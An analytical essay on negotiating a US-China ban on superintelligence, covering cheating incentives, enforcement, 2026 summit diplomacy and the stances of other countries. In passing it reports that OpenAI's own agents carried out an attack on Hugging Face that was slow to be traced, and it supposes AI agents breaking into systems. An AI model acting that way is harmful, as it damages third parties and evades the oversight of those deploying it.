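Suppose inspectors found an illegal computing cluster in a country that traded with both the United States and China. Washington and Beijing could cut off its supply of chips on the same day, freeze its companies' assets and refuse to shelter its researchers. If that failed, they would have to decide which of them should attack. China would not want American bombers near its border, and the United States would not want Chinese bombers in the Gulf. Each would probably have to take the lead against its own friends, which governments are rarely willing to do. Beijing might have to threaten Pakistan, and Washington might have to threaten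 the United Arab Emirates.

### What would hold the two to the deal

Nobody could force the United States or China to keep the ban at an acceptable cost, so each would have to prefer keeping it. Suppose one of them considers cheating. It has a chance *s* of finishing a superintelligence before the other notices and reacts. Otherwise the other finds out, leaves the agreement, and the race starts again. If *W* is the value of finishing first, *C* the value of a renewed race and *K* the value of a ban that both keep, cheating pays only when

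*s* > (*K* − *C*) ÷ (*W* − *C*)

The table sets *K* at zero and uses invented numbers for the rest.

| What the government believes | *W* | *C* | Chance of success needed to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race is only a little dangerous | 100 | −25 | 20% |
| A race is very dangerous | 100 | −400 | 80% |
| A race is very dangerous, and even winning it is risky | 20 | −400 | 95% |

In this calculation, which includes no bombing or sanctions, each side holds back because it wants the other to keep holding back. Inspectors help by making *s* small.

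However, Beijing might not believe an American threat to resume the race. If American leaders believed that any superintelligence would kill everyone, racing China to build one would only bring the disaster forward. A government that doubted the danger could make the threat more convincingly, but it would also be more tempted to cheat. Governments that both feared superintelligence would need a smaller penalty that they were willing to impose, such as cutting off trade in chips.

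Cold War agreements between the superpowers had no better remedy for violations. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union denied the breach until 1989, then agreed to dismantle the radar. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Five years of complaints did not bring Russia into compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

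A country that accused another of breaking an arms treaty could safely spend years complaining, because one radar or one type of missile would not decide a war. But a government with a large stock of idle chips might break a ban on superintelligence and finish a dangerous training run in less than two weeks. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need to keep both countries well short of such a run, by setting low limits and leaving few chips available for a sudden breach.

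### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to hold talks on the dangers of AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap".

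The two presidents reached a first agreement in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In the White House's narrower account at the time, the presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither version restricted the AI that companies could build.

Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue the talks, but found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Officials began to discuss an emergency channel shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

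Xi visited Washington in September, and both governments published what they had agreed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists, as its seventh item, an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue in almost the same words but calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

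The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, as he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI in general, not specifically about the systems a ban would forbid.

The incident channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The first step matters because a government cannot warn a rival about an incident its companies have not discovered or reported. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

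The channel would also let a government quickly deny responsibility for a failed training run or a power cut. Its rival might not believe the denial, but would have more than its own suspicions to go on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two governments can agree to. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so both sides are reluctant to concede much.

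On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would use the coming Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. The emergency mechanism he had discussed with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly.

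Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI "under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting also included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and said Washington had not yet published its own account.

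Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. It would be hard to hold either government to it, since nobody outside the talks knows its exact terms. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

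The published texts set no limits on AI training, chips or research, and do not even require either government to tell the other before a large training run begins.

Small steps can lead to larger ones, however. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Nine years would be a long time in AI, because at the threefold yearly rate the computing needed to train a given model would fall almost 20,000-fold.

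### What Washington wants

Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Republic World's *'Looking Forward to Historic Trilateral'*). He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people would have to watch. An agreement between the United States and China might not count as "globalist", but a ban is plainly meant to control and stifle the technology.

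In September Trump was blunter about China. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading," he told reporters, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, roughly twice the 2025 estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Trump suspects that Chinese calls for caution are a trap, just as Chinese officials suspect that American limits are. The larger he believes the lead is, the more he would think the United States stood to lose from a freeze.

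At home, the Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as morally binding, but it has no legal force, and its reported terms don't limit what the companies may train.

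In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But according to VOA, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are.

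A slower race would still lead to superintelligence, so pacing falls well short of a ban. But pacing could make a ban easier to negotiate, because evaluators who already worked inside American laboratories could show foreign inspectors how to do the same job.

Reposting Wang's essay, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote that Congress must pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence" without waiting for 2027. A ban would need much more support to become law. The Republicans suffered setbacks in the November elections, and a new Congress takes office in January, but William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on chip exports as well. The politicians most open to a ban may therefore also favour measures that make China less willing to join one.

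Voters seem more cautious about AI than the president. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and in January 2025, 60 per cent of Britons told YouGov that they would outlaw AI smarter than humans. Campaign groups commissioned both polls. People who support a ban also may not support bombing those who break it. Opinion on Iran gives some idea of how they might react. In a CNN poll taken just after the American strikes of June 2025, 56 per cent of Americans disapproved and 44 per cent approved, although they had been hearing about the danger of an Iranian bomb for two decades.

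### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders speak more warmly of international rules. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which would set governance rules and treat AI as a "public good for the international community" (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). In Washington in September 2026 he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and jointly prevent its misuse (Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*).

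Xi's phrase about human control is close to the fear of losing control of a superintelligence, but it would still allow a government to build one if it believed it could stay in charge. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 also calls for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others from doing so. A ban would treat countries equally in that none could build superintelligence. But Beijing would have to help deny chips to governments that refused to join, which is the kind of obstruction it has condemned.

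The MIRI council's design better suits China's demand for equal status. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and that reciprocity means neither side stands above the other (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). He was describing the whole relationship, not AI in particular. But a ban would remove the most extreme unilateral advantage either country could gain, and the veto would prevent either from being outvoted.

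The draft could also give China something it has wanted since Geneva by letting its companies openly buy American chips and run existing models on them under monitoring. Washington would have to give up export controls that it now treats as essential to its lead. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, warns that Beijing may claim to be behind to win such concessions. He also cautions against taking at face value China's claims that it is not interested in artificial general intelligence.

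Others find the claims more believable. Scott Kennedy, an expert on the Chinese economy, says that China sees several races and cares most about spreading AI through manufacturing and robotics. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the suspicion in Washington that this focus is a "fake out" and that China has a programme "hidden in the mountains". But the Los Angeles Times reports that most insiders think Beijing's instructions to its companies show its real aims.

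If China mainly wants useful applications, it would lose little under a ban and should accept one on good terms. If only a shortage of chips is holding it back from pursuing superintelligence, a deal that ended the shortage would need very good inspections. American negotiators can begin without deciding which account is right, because the inspections China agreed to would be evidence of its aims.

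### Russia and the Security Council

Russia is unlikely to win a race to superintelligence, so a ban that bound the United States and China would protect it while requiring it to give up little. Russia also wants recognition as an equal. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, President Putin said that international security depends largely on Russia, China and the United States, according to Sputnik's *International Security Largely Depends on Russia, China, US* (2026). A council of only the United States and China would exclude Russia.

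The three leaders met together for the first time that afternoon. Putin said afterwards that they had discussed threats from AI (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026)). The accounts seen by the Italian site Key4biz dealt mainly with Ukraine, nuclear weapons, Iran and international security, and Key4biz found no agreement on rules for AI in them. Key4biz's *Trump* observes that Putin offered Russia to Asia as a digital partner even though it lacks the industrial capacity that the United States and China have across the AI supply chain.

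Russia could still demand something in return for its consent. It might ask for a seat on the council, relief from sanctions or concessions over Ukraine, and it could use its Security Council veto to bargain. A veto would stop the UN from authorising force against a rogue project or obliging every state to impose sanctions, but the United States and China could still withhold their own chips, close their own markets or sign a treaty. Russia's refusal would therefore weaken the legal case for an attack more than it would weaken economic pressure.

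Agreement in the Security Council can also break down for reasons unrelated to the danger that prompted it. Between 2006 and 2017 all five permanent members repeatedly voted for sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

### The Gulf, Europe and countries without frontier projects

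The Gulf states want chips, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have the money and energy to run very large data centres. Under a ban, they could keep that business by hosting existing models subject to inspection. They would probably also ask for air defences, since Iranian drones have hit Amazon's sites. In November both joined the United States and seven other countries in the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

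That declaration could help enforce a ban, since customs officers who look for smuggled chips could do so for any coalition. But China is not part of it. Asked about the agreement, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that Beijing opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. To enforce a ban jointly, Washington would have to share shipping records and other intelligence with China, which much of the present system is meant to exclude.

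European governments have more leverage than one would expect from their AI companies. ASML is Dutch, and Britain and France each have a veto in the Security Council. The European Union already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so it has officials and laws it could adapt to a lower limit. It would most want a vote. WFTV's *For Putin, sharing a spotlight with Trump and Xi boosts his profile* describes deep European suspicion of the Shenzhen meeting and comparisons with Yalta, where three leaders settled much of Europe's future in 1945. Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026) reports similar fears that the three might divide the world into spheres of influence. A ban could come close to creating such spheres if the United States and China each policed its own friends.

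Countries with no frontier project would give up little by forgoing superintelligence, and they would gain protection from a disaster they could neither cause nor prevent. They would worry mainly about having access to AI for schools, hospitals and industry, and about whether the two powers might withdraw it over an unrelated dispute. A supply of monitored chips guaranteed in the agreement would matter more to them than a general promise to share benefits.

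### Why a joint ban may look like a cartel

To outsiders, the MIRI coalition could look much like a cartel, a group of producers that limits competition to protect its members. Its two leaders would own most of the world's AI chips and many of the best existing models, approve other countries' purchases, and veto any finding against themselves. Newcomers could not train models as capable as those the leaders had built before the ban.

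China once made this complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it condemned as an attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to preserve their dominance. China joined the treaty only in 1992. India still refuses to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory for letting five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

The MIRI draft avoids that complaint because it also binds the countries leading it. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. They answer that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That argument is strong for anyone who thinks superintelligence is near, but a government that doubts it will be concerned mostly about two foreign powers inspecting its data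 centres.

The cartel problem would be worst if the two leaders changed the rules for their own benefit. The small council that can lower a limit quickly could also raise one quickly, and other countries might suspect that the two had privately agreed to resume development. The coalition could reduce that fear by letting Washington and Beijing lower limits on their own but raise them only with the approval of a majority of all members.

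It could also give other members a vote on breaches by smaller states, as MIRI's earlier draft did. Decisions would take longer, and either power might refuse to sign if members could ever vote on its own breaches. But the coalition would depend on other countries' customs officers, chip suppliers and informants, who would be more likely to help enforce rules their own governments had helped to write.
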